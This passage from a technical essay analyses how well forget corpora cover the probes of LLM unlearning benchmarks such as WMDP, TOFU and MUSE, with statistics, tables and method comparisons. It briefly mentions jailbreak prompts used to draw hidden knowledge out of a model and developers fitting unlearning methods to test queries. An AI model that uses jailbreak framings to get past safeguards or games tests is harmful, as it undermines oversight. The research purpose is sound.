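False negatives come mainly from the search, because a judge given only three passages can't find an answer in the fourth. Kim and colleagues searched a small set of pairs about one author at a time, whereas the WMDP cybersecurity corpus would yield about 40,000 passages of 200 tokens each, so it would make sense to retrieve more passages per question. Reading 20 passages for each of the 1,987 questions would take about eight million tokens, roughly the length of the corpus, which is practical.

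### A causal test

The most direct way to measure the overlap is to train a model on the corpus and see which probes it learns to answer. The model must lack the relevant knowledge at the start. If it can answer a probe after training but not before, it probably learned the answer from the corpus.

The closest published experiment is Hu and colleagues' test of how easily unlearned models relearn what they have lost. They trained several models for 200 steps on 40 of TOFU's 400 forget pairs and measured the average probability the models assigned to the correct answers on the forget set.

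| Model before the extra training | Gain in average probability |
|---|---|
| Reference model, never trained on the forget set | 0.05 |
| Unlearned with SHRED | 0.15 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.47 |
| Unlearned with RMU | 0.67 |

If the average runs over all 400 questions, memorising 40 answers can raise it by at most 0.10. The much larger gains for NPO and RMU must then come mostly from knowledge that was still in the models. An unlearned model is therefore unsuitable for measuring coverage, because a few documents can revive answers they don't contain. The same could happen with an ordinary model that has partly learned the subject.

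Training a clean model on a whole forget corpus and testing it on every probe remains a proposal. Suppose the model starts by guessing on four-option questions and learns a share $r$ of the answers that the corpus covers. If $C$ is the coverage, accuracy should rise by

$$\text{gain} = 0.75\,r\,C$$

If the corpus covered 10% of the cybersecurity questions and the model learned it perfectly, accuracy on those questions would rise from 25% to 32.5%. With 1,987 questions, random guessing would give the resulting coverage estimate a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points. Results for individual probes would be much less reliable, since a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time. Repeating the training several times and comparing the probability of the correct option, not just the final choice, would help.

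Scores on some probes may improve even if the corpus doesn't contain the answers, because any training on technical text could make a model better at reading code or more familiar with the jargon. Training a second copy of the model on similar documents without the answers would show how large this effect is. Only the difference between the two copies' scores should count towards coverage.

False negatives are probably more common. A model may not learn a fact mentioned only once in eight million tokens, so $r$ is likely to be well below 1, and dividing the gain by 0.75 underestimates coverage.

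The main obstacle is finding a clean model, one that can interpret technical prose but has not learned the cybersecurity facts in the questions. Most capable models were trained on a lot of cybersecurity text, so researchers might have to train a clean one on filtered data. This makes the causal test too expensive for routine use, but it could serve as an occasional check on the other measures.

### Labelling a sample by hand

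Retrieve-then-judge is the best candidate for routine use, provided someone measures the judge's errors. The protocol below is a proposal, but its statistical formulas are standard.

It begins with a random sample of probes that people label by hand. To estimate a coverage of about $C$ to within a margin $E$ with 95% confidence, the sample needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,C(1-C)}{E^2}$$

probes. For a coverage of 20% and a margin of five percentage points, that is

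$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.20 \times 0.80}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

A margin of three points would require 683 probes. Without a rough estimate of the coverage, 385 probes are enough for a five-point margin whatever the true value. These numbers assume a very large set of probes. WMDP has only 1,987 cybersecurity questions, so about 219 would be enough instead of 246.

Two people should label each probe independently, without knowing the judge's verdict or how any unlearned model answered. At five minutes per probe, 246 probes would take each person about 20 hours. They can't read the whole corpus either, so they need a good search tool and must be able to try their own queries. If they see only the passages the judge was given, they will miss whatever its search missed. Even then, "uncovered" means only that two people looked for the answer and didn't find it.

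### Correcting the judge

Suppose the hand labels and the judge's verdicts compare as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Judge: covered | Judge: uncovered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand: covered | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| By hand: uncovered | 20 | 176 | 196 |
| Total | 60 | 186 | 246 |

The judge finds 80% of the covered probes and wrongly accepts about 10% of the uncovered ones. There are far more uncovered probes than covered ones, so wrong acceptances outnumber misses two to one and the judge overestimates coverage.

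The sample provides a simple correction. Let $J$ be the share of all 1,987 probes that the judge calls covered. For each probe $i$ in the sample, let $y_i$ be 1 if the people call it covered and 0 otherwise, and let $j_i$ be the same for the judge. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat{C} = J + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - j_i)$$

If the judge calls 24% of all probes covered, the corrected coverage is 0.24 + (50 − 60)/246, or about 20%.

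The margin of error is about 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the hand labels alone, so at this error rate the judge makes the overall estimate only slightly more precise. The judge is useful mainly because it labels every probe, so the effects of unlearning on covered and uncovered questions can be compared. The hand sample contains only 50 covered questions. If one answer in five changes during unlearning, the margin on their drop in accuracy is about 12 points. The judge would mark about 477 questions as covered, which reduces the margin to four points.

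### Reporting the two drops separately

The final step is to report the drop in accuracy separately for covered and uncovered probes. Kim and colleagues did this for requested and omitted facts in their TOFU experiment, and needed no judge because they had made the split themselves.

In a real domain, the judge's mistakes blur the difference between the two groups. In the invented example, two thirds of the probes that the judge calls covered really are covered, and so are 5.4% of those it calls uncovered. Suppose a method lowers accuracy by 15 points on covered questions and by 1 point on uncovered ones. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the effects of unlearning, the observed drops will be

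$$d_1 = 0.667 \times 15 + 0.333 \times 1 \approx 10.3, \qquad d_0 = 0.054 \times 15 + 0.946 \times 1 \approx 1.8$$

where $d_1$ is the drop for probes that the judge calls covered and $d_0$ the drop for the others. The method would look less selective than it is. Dividing the difference between the observed drops by the difference between the two shares recovers the true difference:

$$\Delta_c - \Delta_u = \frac{d_1 - d_0}{0.667 - 0.054} \approx 14$$

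Here $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_u$ are the true drops on covered and uncovered questions. The correction makes the estimate less precise. If one answer in five changes, the margin of error on those 14 points is at least 7.5 points, and uncertainty about the two shares would widen it. A more accurate judge would help more than a larger hand sample.

The report would be easier to interpret if it also gave each group's starting accuracy, since accuracy that starts near 25% can't fall much. Separate results for skill questions, such as those on tracing a program, would also help, because these questions would otherwise dominate the uncovered group.

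The remaining figure is the drop on unrelated questions. Kim and colleagues subtract general damage from both of their groups, so that a model that has become worse at everything doesn't appear to have forgotten the omitted facts. They define the effect on those facts as

$$E_{\text{omitted}} = \Delta\mathcal{L}(\text{omitted facts}) - \Delta\mathcal{L}(\text{retain set})$$

where $\Delta\mathcal{L}$ is the increase in the model's loss. When they calculated this for the first step of gradient ascent with three larger forget sets, the effect on omitted facts was between −0.01 and 0.03, on a scale where the effect on requested facts was between 0.57 and 0.97. For WMDP, the same subtraction would separate spillover within cybersecurity from damage to the model as a whole.

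## How much of a forget corpus do the probes test?

The reverse gap, facts in the corpus that no probe tests, can be wide even when coverage is almost complete, as it is in MUSE. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) estimates that MUSE's 100 questions test 0.8% of the facts in its news articles and 7.1% of those in the Harry Potter books.

### Turning a corpus into a list of facts

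Jiang and colleagues had to count the facts in the corpus before they could calculate such a share. Their system, LUCID, splits the corpus into passages and works out which names the pronouns refer to. It then runs REBEL, a model trained to extract relations from text. REBEL outputs each fact as a triple, made up of two entities and the relation between them, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School). It found 24,763 triples in the news articles and 41,123 in the books, or about two per passage.

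LUCID repeats the extraction on the retain set and deletes every triple that appears in both lists, which removes about a third of each forget list. It then gives each remaining triple and its source passage to a language model, DeepSeek-V3, which writes roughly four questions per triple, all answerable from the passage alone. This produced 69,609 questions about the news articles and 111,855 about the books.

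The lists contain many errors. When Jiang and colleagues checked 100 passages from each corpus by hand, 76% of the news triples and 61% of the book triples matched the text. Triples also capture motives and sequences of events poorly, so LUCID probably misses many such facts.

LUCID counts a fact as tested if both of its entities match entities in MUSE's questions. This count is generous, because a question that mentions Harry Potter and Hogwarts can match every fact linking the two, including facts it doesn't test.

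| Facts counted | Total | Matched by MUSE's questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, all facts | 24,763 | 193 | 0.78% |
| News, facts absent from the retain set | 16,912 | 102 | 0.60% |
| Books, all facts | 41,123 | 2,922 | 7.11% |
| Books, facts absent from the retain set | 27,254 | 473 | 1.74% |

The 100 questions for Books produced 2,922 matches, or about 29 facts per question, which is implausible. If each question tests one fact, MUSE tests about 0.4% of the facts in News and 0.2% in Books.

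### What happened when more facts were tested

Testing a small share of the corpus can be enough to estimate how much a model still knows. A random sample of 100 facts gives an estimate to within about ten percentage points, whether the corpus contains a thousand facts or a million. The same sample is much less useful for showing that nothing remains. Even if a model failed all 100 questions, it could still know up to 3% of the facts (at 95% confidence), which is about 500 of the 16,912 in News.

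Jiang and colleagues put both sets of questions to a model before and after unlearning, and counted the answers that contained every word of the correct one. On News, the original model gave 33 such answers to MUSE's questions and 4,688 to LUCID's. They describe this as a 142-fold increase in detection power, but LUCID has about 700 times as many questions, so a smaller share of its questions got such an answer.

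It is more informative to compare how far each method reduced the count.

| Method | News, MUSE's questions | News, LUCID's questions | Books, MUSE's questions | Books, LUCID's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting on retain texts | 45% | 21% | 76% | 26% |
| NPO with the same penalty | 42% | 19% | 84% | 27% |
| NPO with ordinary training on retain texts | 18% | 5% | 100% | 70% |
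| Task vectors | 0% | −4% | 0% | 1% |

The task vectors method trains a copy of the model further on the forget texts and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. The negative figure means the model gave more correct answers afterwards.

The methods rank in the same order on both sets of questions, as expected from sampling theory, but the reductions are much smaller on LUCID's. MUSE's questions may be unrepresentative, or a model may be able to answer more of LUCID's without having read the text. A retrained reference model would help decide between these explanations, but the results don't include one.

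The ranking did change when Jiang and colleagues used a second model to judge whether an answer meant the same as the correct one. On Books, NPO with retain training came last on MUSE's questions, with 34 correct answers compared with 15 before unlearning. It came first on LUCID's questions, where it cut the number of correct answers by 53%. Lee and colleagues found that this method's answers shared no words with the correct ones and that its score on the retain set fell from 66.9 to 22.8, so the judge may have wrongly accepted empty or garbled answers.

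### Testing the same fact in several ways

A single question may not be enough to test whether a model has forgotten a fact. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) used several methods to remove 25 facts about the *Challenger* disaster from Llama 3.2 3B, training only on direct questions. They asked about each fact in three ways. A direct question names the disaster and asks, for example, how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question gives the 73 seconds and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question describes the event without naming it, as "the disaster of January 1986". A fact counted as known if the model correctly answered any version of any question about it.

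Direct questions alone recovered 4% of the facts after RMU and 16% after NPO. Adding indirect and reverse questions raised these figures to 100% and 96%, so RMU went from looking better than NPO to looking slightly worse. Reverse questions may exaggerate the failure to unlearn, since so few space shuttles have been lost that the name is easy to guess. But even without reverse questions, the figure was 80% for RMU and 28% for NPO.

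TOFU shows a similar pattern. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model revealed the target knowledge on 98% of direct questions before RMU was applied and 4% after. On indirect questions, which leave out the author's name, the share fell only from 15.6% to 14.6%.

### Facts that the retain set also contains

Some correct answers are not failures at all. Let $K_f$ be the knowledge in the forget texts and $K_r$ the knowledge in the retain texts. The retrained reference learns everything in $K_r$, including whatever the forget texts also state. Unlearning should therefore remove only

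$$K_f \setminus K_r$$

which is the knowledge found in the forget texts alone.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *DUSK*, to test this. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles. Sixty professors appear in every document, and each document has 12 more of its own. The task is to forget one document. The table gives word-overlap scores out of 100 for the reference and three of the nine methods they tested. The last column is an average that gives equal weight to each of the 72 professors in the forgotten document.

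| Model | Facts only in the forgotten document | Shared facts | All facts in the forgotten document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 96.1 |
| Retrained reference | 5.2 | 98.3 | 82.8 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 46.3 |
| TAU, which combines gradient ascent with task vectors | 27.5 | 33.5 | 32.5 |

An evaluator who saw only the last column and assumed lower was better would rank TAU first and the reference behind all three methods. The separate scores show that TAU mostly destroyed shared knowledge. Some of this damage occurred because Jeung and colleagues kept training each method until its score on facts found only in the other documents dropped below 70.

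Even when a fact is shared, the reference model was never trained on the forgotten document's wording of it, so a model that continues the document word for word has still failed to forget it.

In MUSE, the overlap is largest in Books, where the retain set is a Harry Potter fan wiki. Subtracting the rows of the earlier table shows that MUSE's questions match 18% of the facts shared with the wiki, but only 1.7% of those found only in the books. GPT-4 generated the questions from excerpts of the books, and they probably focus on the same prominent characters and places as the wiki.

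Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of shared facts on News. Removing these facts cut the number of LUCID questions by 45%, from 126,224 to 69,609, but the number of word-for-word correct answers fell by 71% to 73%, depending on the unlearning method. If the smaller set is a subset of the larger one, the unlearned models answered 17% to 24% of the removed questions correctly, compared with 5% to 7% of the questions that remained.

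Shared facts also raised the average word-overlap score by 20% to 26%. A higher score on forget questions makes unlearning look less effective, although Jiang and colleagues write at one point that the increase makes it look more effective. An earlier version of the paper, *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning via Knowledge Graph Traversal* (2025), correctly describes the effect as inflated memorisation.

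LUCID can't find every shared fact, because it deletes a triple only if the retain set contains an identical one. It also can't detect knowledge from the model's original training. Jiang and colleagues illustrate their audit with a question about when the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland. An unlearned model still correctly answers 1472, but it could have learned that date from any history of Scotland.

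A model can also guess facts that it has never seen. In the TOFU experiment, the retrained reference revealed the target knowledge on 23.75% of the direct questions. When asked how Baku had inspired one invented author, it mentioned the city's rich history and culture, as did the correct answer. It had learned from the other authors' profiles what such answers usually contain.

Whether a correct answer to a shared question is acceptable depends on the purpose of the removal. A publisher who wants one article forgotten has no claim on facts that other outlets also reported. But if the aim is to remove hazardous knowledge, a fact is just as dangerous when it also appears in the retain set. The retrained reference is then the wrong standard, and the hazardous facts need to be removed from the retain set too.

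### Prompts that mix forget and retain material

A single prompt can also mix knowledge the model should forget with knowledge it should keep. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built the BLUR benchmark to test this. One of its prompts asks what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised, then for the name of a kingdom in *His Dark Materials*, a different series of novels. A model that had never read Harry Potter should still be able to answer the second question.

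BLUR measures how much of the original model's answer to the second question survives unlearning. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter material, the score was 0.31 when the question was asked alone and 0.14 when it followed a Harry Potter question. On WMDP, the score fell from 0.23 to 0.06. Unlearning may not explain the whole drop, because Hu, Kale and colleagues give no score for the original model on the combined prompts. In one of their examples, the original model also stated a theorem differently when it had to answer a virology question first.

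In a second, cleaner test, they replaced one wrong option in multiple-choice questions from MMLU with a term from the forget corpus, so a question about abstract algebra might include the name of a viral protein among its options. After unlearning on WMDP, RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the other methods with reported scores changed by less than two points. RMU therefore seems to react to the vocabulary of the forget corpus even when the question is unrelated to the corpus's content.

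Some questions don't clearly belong to either side. Hu, Kale and colleagues give the example of whether Botox (botulinum toxin) is an appropriate treatment for migraines. The toxin is a potential weapon, but the question is about ordinary medicine.

### What a score can mean

The beekeeping example shows how a score's meaning depends on whether a fact is in the corpus and whether a probe tests it. The right-hand column covers untested facts, which have no scores, so it shows what the scores of tested facts in the same row suggest about the untested ones.

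| | A probe tests the fact | No probe tests the fact |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | *Where the varroa mite breeds.* Low score: the method removed the fact, or the model can no longer answer such questions. High score: removal failed, unless the retain set contains the fact or the model can guess it. | *What the grille in a hive is for.* Low scores elsewhere in the row: most such facts have probably gone, but some may remain. High scores: most probably remain. |
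| Not in the corpus | *What the waggle dance conveys.* Low score: spillover, or the model never knew the answer. High score: little spillover, which is good for instance-level removal but bad for domain-level removal. | *How bees cool a hive.* Low scores elsewhere in the row: the model has probably lost other knowledge of bees too. High scores: most of it probably remains, but there may be losses that nobody has measured. |

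In their survey, Xu and colleagues treat a claim of removal as unsupported when tests are missing. By that standard, the top-right cell is a serious problem for WMDP. If its cybersecurity corpus contains as many facts per token as MUSE's news articles, its eight million tokens hold about 250,000 facts. At 10–15% coverage, about 200 to 300 of the benchmark's questions are covered. If each tests one fact, together they test about 0.1% of the corpus's facts. Code may contain fewer facts than news, but even at a tenth of the density, the share would be only about 1%. If the covered questions were a fair sample and the model could still answer multiple-choice questions on the subject, chance-level scores on all of them could show that most of the corpus's facts were gone, but not that any particular untested fact was.

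## Can a better forget corpus close the gap?

A forget corpus that stated every fact the probes test would close the coverage gap. The four ways researchers have tried to build better corpora differ mainly in where the facts come from.

| Source of the facts | What the builder starts with | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks written by another language model | The name of a domain | Not measured |
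| Text written by the model that will be unlearned | The name of a domain | Not measured |
| The same model's answers about a person, checked for consistency | The person's name | 37.8% of the known facts in a test on TOFU |
| Sentences written from the benchmark's questions | The questions and their answers | Complete for the chosen questions |

A fuller corpus should matter most for a method such as SHRED, whose effects stay mostly within the corpus. The main comparisons use RMU and other methods whose effects spread well beyond it, so a low score in those comparisons is weak evidence that the corpus covers most of what the probes test.

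### Textbooks and the model's own text

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, start with only the name of a domain. They have GPT-4o-mini divide the domain into ten subdomains. For each subdomain, it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences, from elementary school pupils to PhD students. It then writes five textbook-style chapters on each of the 800 bullet points. Zhu and colleagues split the 4,000 chapters into sentences and keep the 20,000 longest.

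For beekeeping, such an outline would almost certainly include bee behaviour, including the waggle dance, which the three pages leave out. It would help less with questions about particular tools, since a cybersecurity textbook is unlikely to explain, for example, the first step in setting up Empire's OneDrive listener.

Xu and colleagues built BiForget to generate the forget corpus from the target model itself. The model lists concepts in the domain, then answers template questions about each one. This step ends when new text no longer adds variety. To reach knowledge that ordinary questions miss, BiForget then collects 1,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, such as a scene in which a villain explains a plan. It also generates 1,000 question-answer pairs and keeps those to which the model assigns unusually high probability, a sign of memorisation.

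Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for preferring the model's own text. Let $g_f$ be the average gradient over the true forget texts, which nobody can list, and $g(q)$ the average gradient over synthetic texts drawn from a distribution $q$. If similar texts always have similar gradients, then

$$\lVert g(q) - g_f \rVert \le L \, W_1(q, p_f)$$

where $p_f$ is the distribution of the true forget texts, $W_1$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, and $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change from one text to another. Xu and colleagues assume that the target model's text is closer to $p_f$ than another model's text, and conclude that its gradient must also be closer to $g_f$. That doesn't follow. The formula gives only an upper limit on each error, and the text with the lower limit can still have the larger error. With limits of 2 and 3, for example, the actual errors could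 be 1.9 and 0.5.

A simpler argument is that unlearning only has to remove what the model knows. Llama 3 8B answers 47.2% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions correctly. If it either knows an answer or guesses among four options, the share it knows is

$$\frac{0.472 - 0.25}{0.75} \approx 0.30$$

A corpus would then need to cover only that 30% of the questions. Prompting the model to write out the facts it has learned could in principle supply exactly what is needed. It may still miss some facts, because a model can pick the right answer from four options without producing it in reply to an open question.

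### What the scores follow

Xu and colleagues compared five corpora on Llama 3 8B, using RMU for all of them. Three were the official, textbook and BiForget corpora, and the other two were simpler ones from Zhu and colleagues. For the "keyword" corpus, GPT-4o-mini listed key facts about a word that stands for the domain. For the "filtered" corpus, it selected relevant passages from two large public collections of training text. GSM8K is a test of grade-school mathematics.

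| Forget corpus | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.1% | 47.2% | 63.8% | 73.1% |
| Official WMDP | 28.4% | 26.3% | 59.1% | 72.6% |
| Textbooks | 33.0% | 27.2% | 45.0% | 71.5% |
| Keyword | 70.4% | 38.2% | 62.1% | 71.6% |
| Filtered | 55.8% | 46.9% | 49.4% | 72.2% |
| BiForget | 26.5% | 28.6% | 62.7% | 72.6% |

BiForget did best in biology and lowered the MMLU score by only about one point. The official corpus did best in cybersecurity. Xu and colleagues attribute BiForget's weaker result there to Llama's poor knowledge of the subject, which makes its text a less faithful sample. The cybersecurity difference is small enough to be chance with RMU, but it was larger with ELM, another unlearning method, at 33.9% for BiForget and 27.1% for the official corpus.

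Neither team measured coverage, so the differences in the table may not mean that the keyword corpus covers almost no biology questions while BiForget covers most of them. Several other results are evidence against that interpretation.

The same keyword corpus, with the same coverage, affected models differently. When Zhu and colleagues used it with RMU, Mistral 7B's biology accuracy fell from 67.5% to 45.7%, while Llama 3 8B's stayed at about 71%. In cybersecurity, the keyword corpus lowered Mistral's accuracy from 41.5% to 23.0%, slightly below the 24.4% they got with the official corpus.

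The unlearning method and its settings matter as much as the corpus. With textbooks as the corpus, Llama's cybersecurity score ended at 27.2% with RMU, 28.0% with OBLIVIATE and 45.3% with ELM. Zhu and colleagues also ran RMU on Llama with biology textbooks and got a score of 49.2%, while Xu and colleagues report 33.0%. The two teams' biology scores for the official, keyword and filtered corpora agree to within one point. Xu and colleagues' lower textbook score came with an MMLU score of 45.0% instead of 59.7%, so they probably used a more aggressive setting for that run.

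RMU also uses too little text for the coverage of the whole corpus to matter much. Zhu and colleagues ran it for 50 or 100 steps with four texts per step, cutting each text to 512 tokens. A run therefore used at most 400 texts, or about 205,000 tokens, which is 2% of the textbook sentences and under 3% of the eight million tokens in the official cybersecurity corpus. Xu and colleagues used the same settings. If RMU lowers the cybersecurity score to near chance with so little text, the other 97% of the official corpus can't have caused the drop. This agrees with Pal and colleagues' finding that 5% of the documents work about as well as all of them.

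Zhu and colleagues came close to testing coverage when they removed the subdomains, audience levels and bullet points from their pipeline. GPT-4o-mini then wrote more repetitive text, which probably covered fewer topics. They scored the results by "unlearning utility", which averages the percentage drop on the target questions with the percentage change on general tests, so a higher figure is better. In biology, utility fell from 17.8 with the full pipeline to 14.2 without the three steps. In cybersecurity, it only fell from 17.3 to 16.9. If missing topics kept RMU and similar methods from working in cybersecurity, the full pipeline should have helped there.

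The style of the text may matter more. On Llama, RMU with textbooks about Harry Potter lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice quiz from 75.6% to 26.2%. With excerpts from the novels, quiz accuracy fell only to 36.8%, while GSM8K accuracy dropped from 75.3% to 20.6%. Novels contain much ordinary narrative and dialogue, so disturbing the model's activations on them is likely to damage its handling of ordinary language. Textbooks repeatedly mention the characters and places that the quiz covers.

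Su and colleagues found a related pattern when they tried to predict how much damage unlearning a set of Wikipedia passages would cause. The forget set's similarity to the evaluation texts in meaning, vocabulary and length was a better predictor than any property of the forget set alone.

A plausible explanation for the results in the table is that a corpus works with RMU when it activates the same features as the questions and few of the features the model uses for other text. The official and BiForget corpora would meet these conditions well. The filtered corpus would meet them badly, since unlearning with it lowered the MMLU score by 14 points and barely lowered the cybersecurity score. Running retrieve-then-judge on all five corpora would show whether coverage adds anything to this explanation.

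### Unlearning facts the model never knew

A larger corpus can also do harm. In the setting that Kim and colleagues study, someone who asks for personal information to be removed cannot see what the model has memorised, so the request may include facts that the model never learned.

To measure the effect, they repeated their experiment on TOFU's invented authors, this time adding five such facts about each author to the request. The table gives the average probability of the right answer after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

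| Facts tested | Before unlearning | Only known facts in the request | Unknown facts added to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts in the request | 0.995 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Facts about other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Facts about real authors | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

The unknown facts barely affected the removal of the known ones but greatly increased the damage to everything else. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the gradients. The model has no memory of an unknown fact to remove, so that fact's gradient overlaps broadly with the gradients of facts the model should keep.

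The size of the gradients probably adds to the problem. When a model gives a token the probability $p$, the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is $1 - p$. This is 0.01 for a memorised token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.95 for an unfamiliar token with a probability of 0.05, so gradient ascent initially pushes 95 times as hard on the unfamiliar token. NPO wouldn't prevent this at the start, when its steps are the same as gradient ascent's. SHRED should be safer in its narrow form, because removing a token with a probability of 0.05 adds only $\log(1/0.95) \approx 0.05$ to its loss.

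The same problem would arise in a domain such as cybersecurity. By the estimate above, a corpus that covered every WMDP cybersecurity question would include the answers to the 70% or so of those questions that Llama 3 8B doesn't know.

Kim and colleagues therefore build the forget set by questioning the model, a procedure they call confession. They prompt the model five times with a person's name and a request for everything it remembers, then have GPT-4o split the answers into single facts. If a fact mentions something with details of its own, such as a book with a publication year, they ask about those details too. They then turn the facts into questions, ask the model each question five times, and discard the facts that its answers tend to contradict.

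This last check improves accuracy the most. Before it, Kim and colleagues had 757 question-answer pairs about the 20 authors, and only 22.7% matched a fact from the model's training data. Afterwards they had 300 pairs, and 43.0% matched. Coverage of the 400 known facts stayed at about 38%. The researchers count a false statement as a legitimate target if the model repeats it consistently, because users will still see it. But by their own measure, over half of the final pairs don't match any fact in the training data.

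Even so, the confession set did less damage than the alternatives. In the facts-never-taught test, it raised the average loss on facts about other authors by 0.11, from a baseline of 0.45. A set of facts about each author that a language model had recalled, 91% of them outside the training data, raised the loss by 3.53.

Gradient ascent on the confession set also lowered the score on the 400 target facts by more than coverage alone would explain. The average probability of the right answer was 0.37 afterward, but it would have been about 0.62 if the method had completely removed the covered 38% and left the rest alone. General damage could explain much of the difference, because the average for facts about other authors also fell, to 0.62. Training on the original 400 pairs, which have complete coverage, lowered the target facts only a little further, to 0.30, but it lowered facts about other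 authors to 0.33, so the removal was hardly selective. The confession set may have caused less spillover because it consists of short questions about single attributes, whereas the original pairs have the same style as the pairs about other authors.

### Writing the corpus from the questions

The surest way to cover a set of questions is to write the corpus from their answers. Sondej and Yang (2025) did this in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They started with a version of WMDP without duplicates or skill questions and kept only questions with answers shorter than 60 characters, which left 189 in biology and 298 in cybersecurity. They had GPT-4.1 write 20 simple sentences stating each answer, but used only three per question because more made unlearning worse. They suspect that the first few sentences were better than the later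 ones.

For their experiments, they also dropped questions on which Llama 3.1 8B did worse than chance, leaving 144 in biology and 203 in cybersecurity. This avoids much of the problem of trying to unlearn facts the model doesn't know. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) used a forget set of 567 biology sentences, three for each of the 189 questions, and tested 95 of them.

Coverage is complete for the chosen questions, but they make up only 11% of WMDP's biology questions and 10% of its cybersecurity questions in the CIR experiments. Suppose Llama answered all 203 cybersecurity questions correctly and a method reduced it to guessing on them without affecting any others. Its accuracy on the full set of 1,987 would then fall by

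$$0.75 \times \frac{203}{1987} \approx 7.7\%$$

or 7.7 percentage points. A good score on the chosen questions is therefore evidence that the method can remove those facts. It leaves open what happened to the other 1,784 questions, and to all the cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP never tests.

That limit is especially important for CIR because the method is designed to avoid spillover. Sondej and Yang illustrate the problem by comparing the weight updates that different sentences would cause in a small Llama model. By this measure, ordinary unlearning of "The capital of France is Paris" affects "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the Paris sentence itself. It affects the Portuguese translation of the Paris sentence only 4% as strongly. Similar wording mattered more than identical meaning, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment with the Enron emails.

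CIR finds the directions common to many texts, in both the activations and the gradients, and removes them from each update before applying it. The remaining update is mostly specific to the fact, so if CIR works as intended, knowledge that the corpus doesn't state should stay in the model. RepSelect follows the same principle. More selective methods therefore need a more complete forget corpus.

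Even complete coverage may not bring a score down to 25%, because some questions are easy to guess. Sondej and Yang tried to restore forgotten cybersecurity answers by retraining the model on other facts. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, compared with 14% of the remaining questions.

### Training on the test passages themselves

Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, tested what complete coverage achieves when someone asks a model to stop reproducing a song or book. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, contains 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. They slide a window along each work, give the model 100 characters and calculate the probability that it reproduces the next 100 exactly. They call a passage extractable if that probability is at least 0.1%.

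Even for a song, whose lyrics can be listed in full, no one can list every text from which a model learned them. Jha and colleagues searched one collection of training data for "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found pieces of it in at least 147 documents. Their examples of web sources for the lyrics include a computer program and a restaurant review that works the chorus into a passage about a sandwich.

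They selected up to 50 works for each model to forget and built forget sets in different ways. For one set, they used BM25, a standard keyword search, to find related passages in the training data. Another contained the test passages, which makes coverage complete, though no real user would have them. They then ran three methods on each set: SimNPO, a variant of NPO; RMU; and UNDIAL, the method that SHRED resembles when it has no anchors. The figures are averages over three models.

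| Forget set | Method | Fewer extractable passages in the requested works | Fewer extractable passages in other works | Change on six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 search results | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 points |
| BM25 search results | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 points |
| BM25 search results | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 points |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 points |
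| Test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 points |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 points |

For a given model, all three methods use the same BM25 set, yet the reduction in the requested works ranges from 10.5% to 98.2%. A small reduction with SimNPO therefore does not prove that the forget set is bad. Complete coverage did not guarantee success either, since RMU removed only 24.5% of the extractable passages from Qwen 3 8B even when it trained on them directly.

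Complete coverage didn't make the removal selective either. Every combination that removed most of the requested passages also removed most of the passages from works nobody had asked the model to forget. Jha and colleagues suspect this happens because the works share supporting text in the training data. The set-up may also contribute, since every forget example has the same form as every test passage, and the retain set is Wikipedia text with no lyrics to preserve.

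The comparison between forget sets isn't entirely fair, because Jha and colleagues ran each method for a fixed number of passes, so larger sets also meant more training. CleanSlate also tests only exact reproduction. A model can stop reproducing a song and still answer questions about it, so the percentages don't carry over to WMDP. But CleanSlate does separate the effect of the forget data from the effect of the method, which a single WMDP score cannot do.

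### Fitting to the test or fixing the target

Li and colleagues didn't want methods to train on WMDP's questions, and training on a corpus written from the answers comes close to that. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks Are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks often leave the target of unlearning ambiguous, which makes it easy to design methods that overfit to the test queries. A developer can then improve the score without removing the knowledge the queries are meant to test. Xu and colleagues cite this paper for evidence that models unlearned on TOFU can still answer paraphrased questions.

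In the beekeeping case, a developer could write a forget corpus with three sentences for each of the ten probes and use a highly selective unlearning method. The model's score would fall to about 25%, and its general abilities would survive. But it could still explain how bees cool a hive, and perhaps even what the waggle dance conveys if asked in Portuguese. Even though the corpus would cover every probe, it would be wrong to say that the model's knowledge of beekeeping had been removed.

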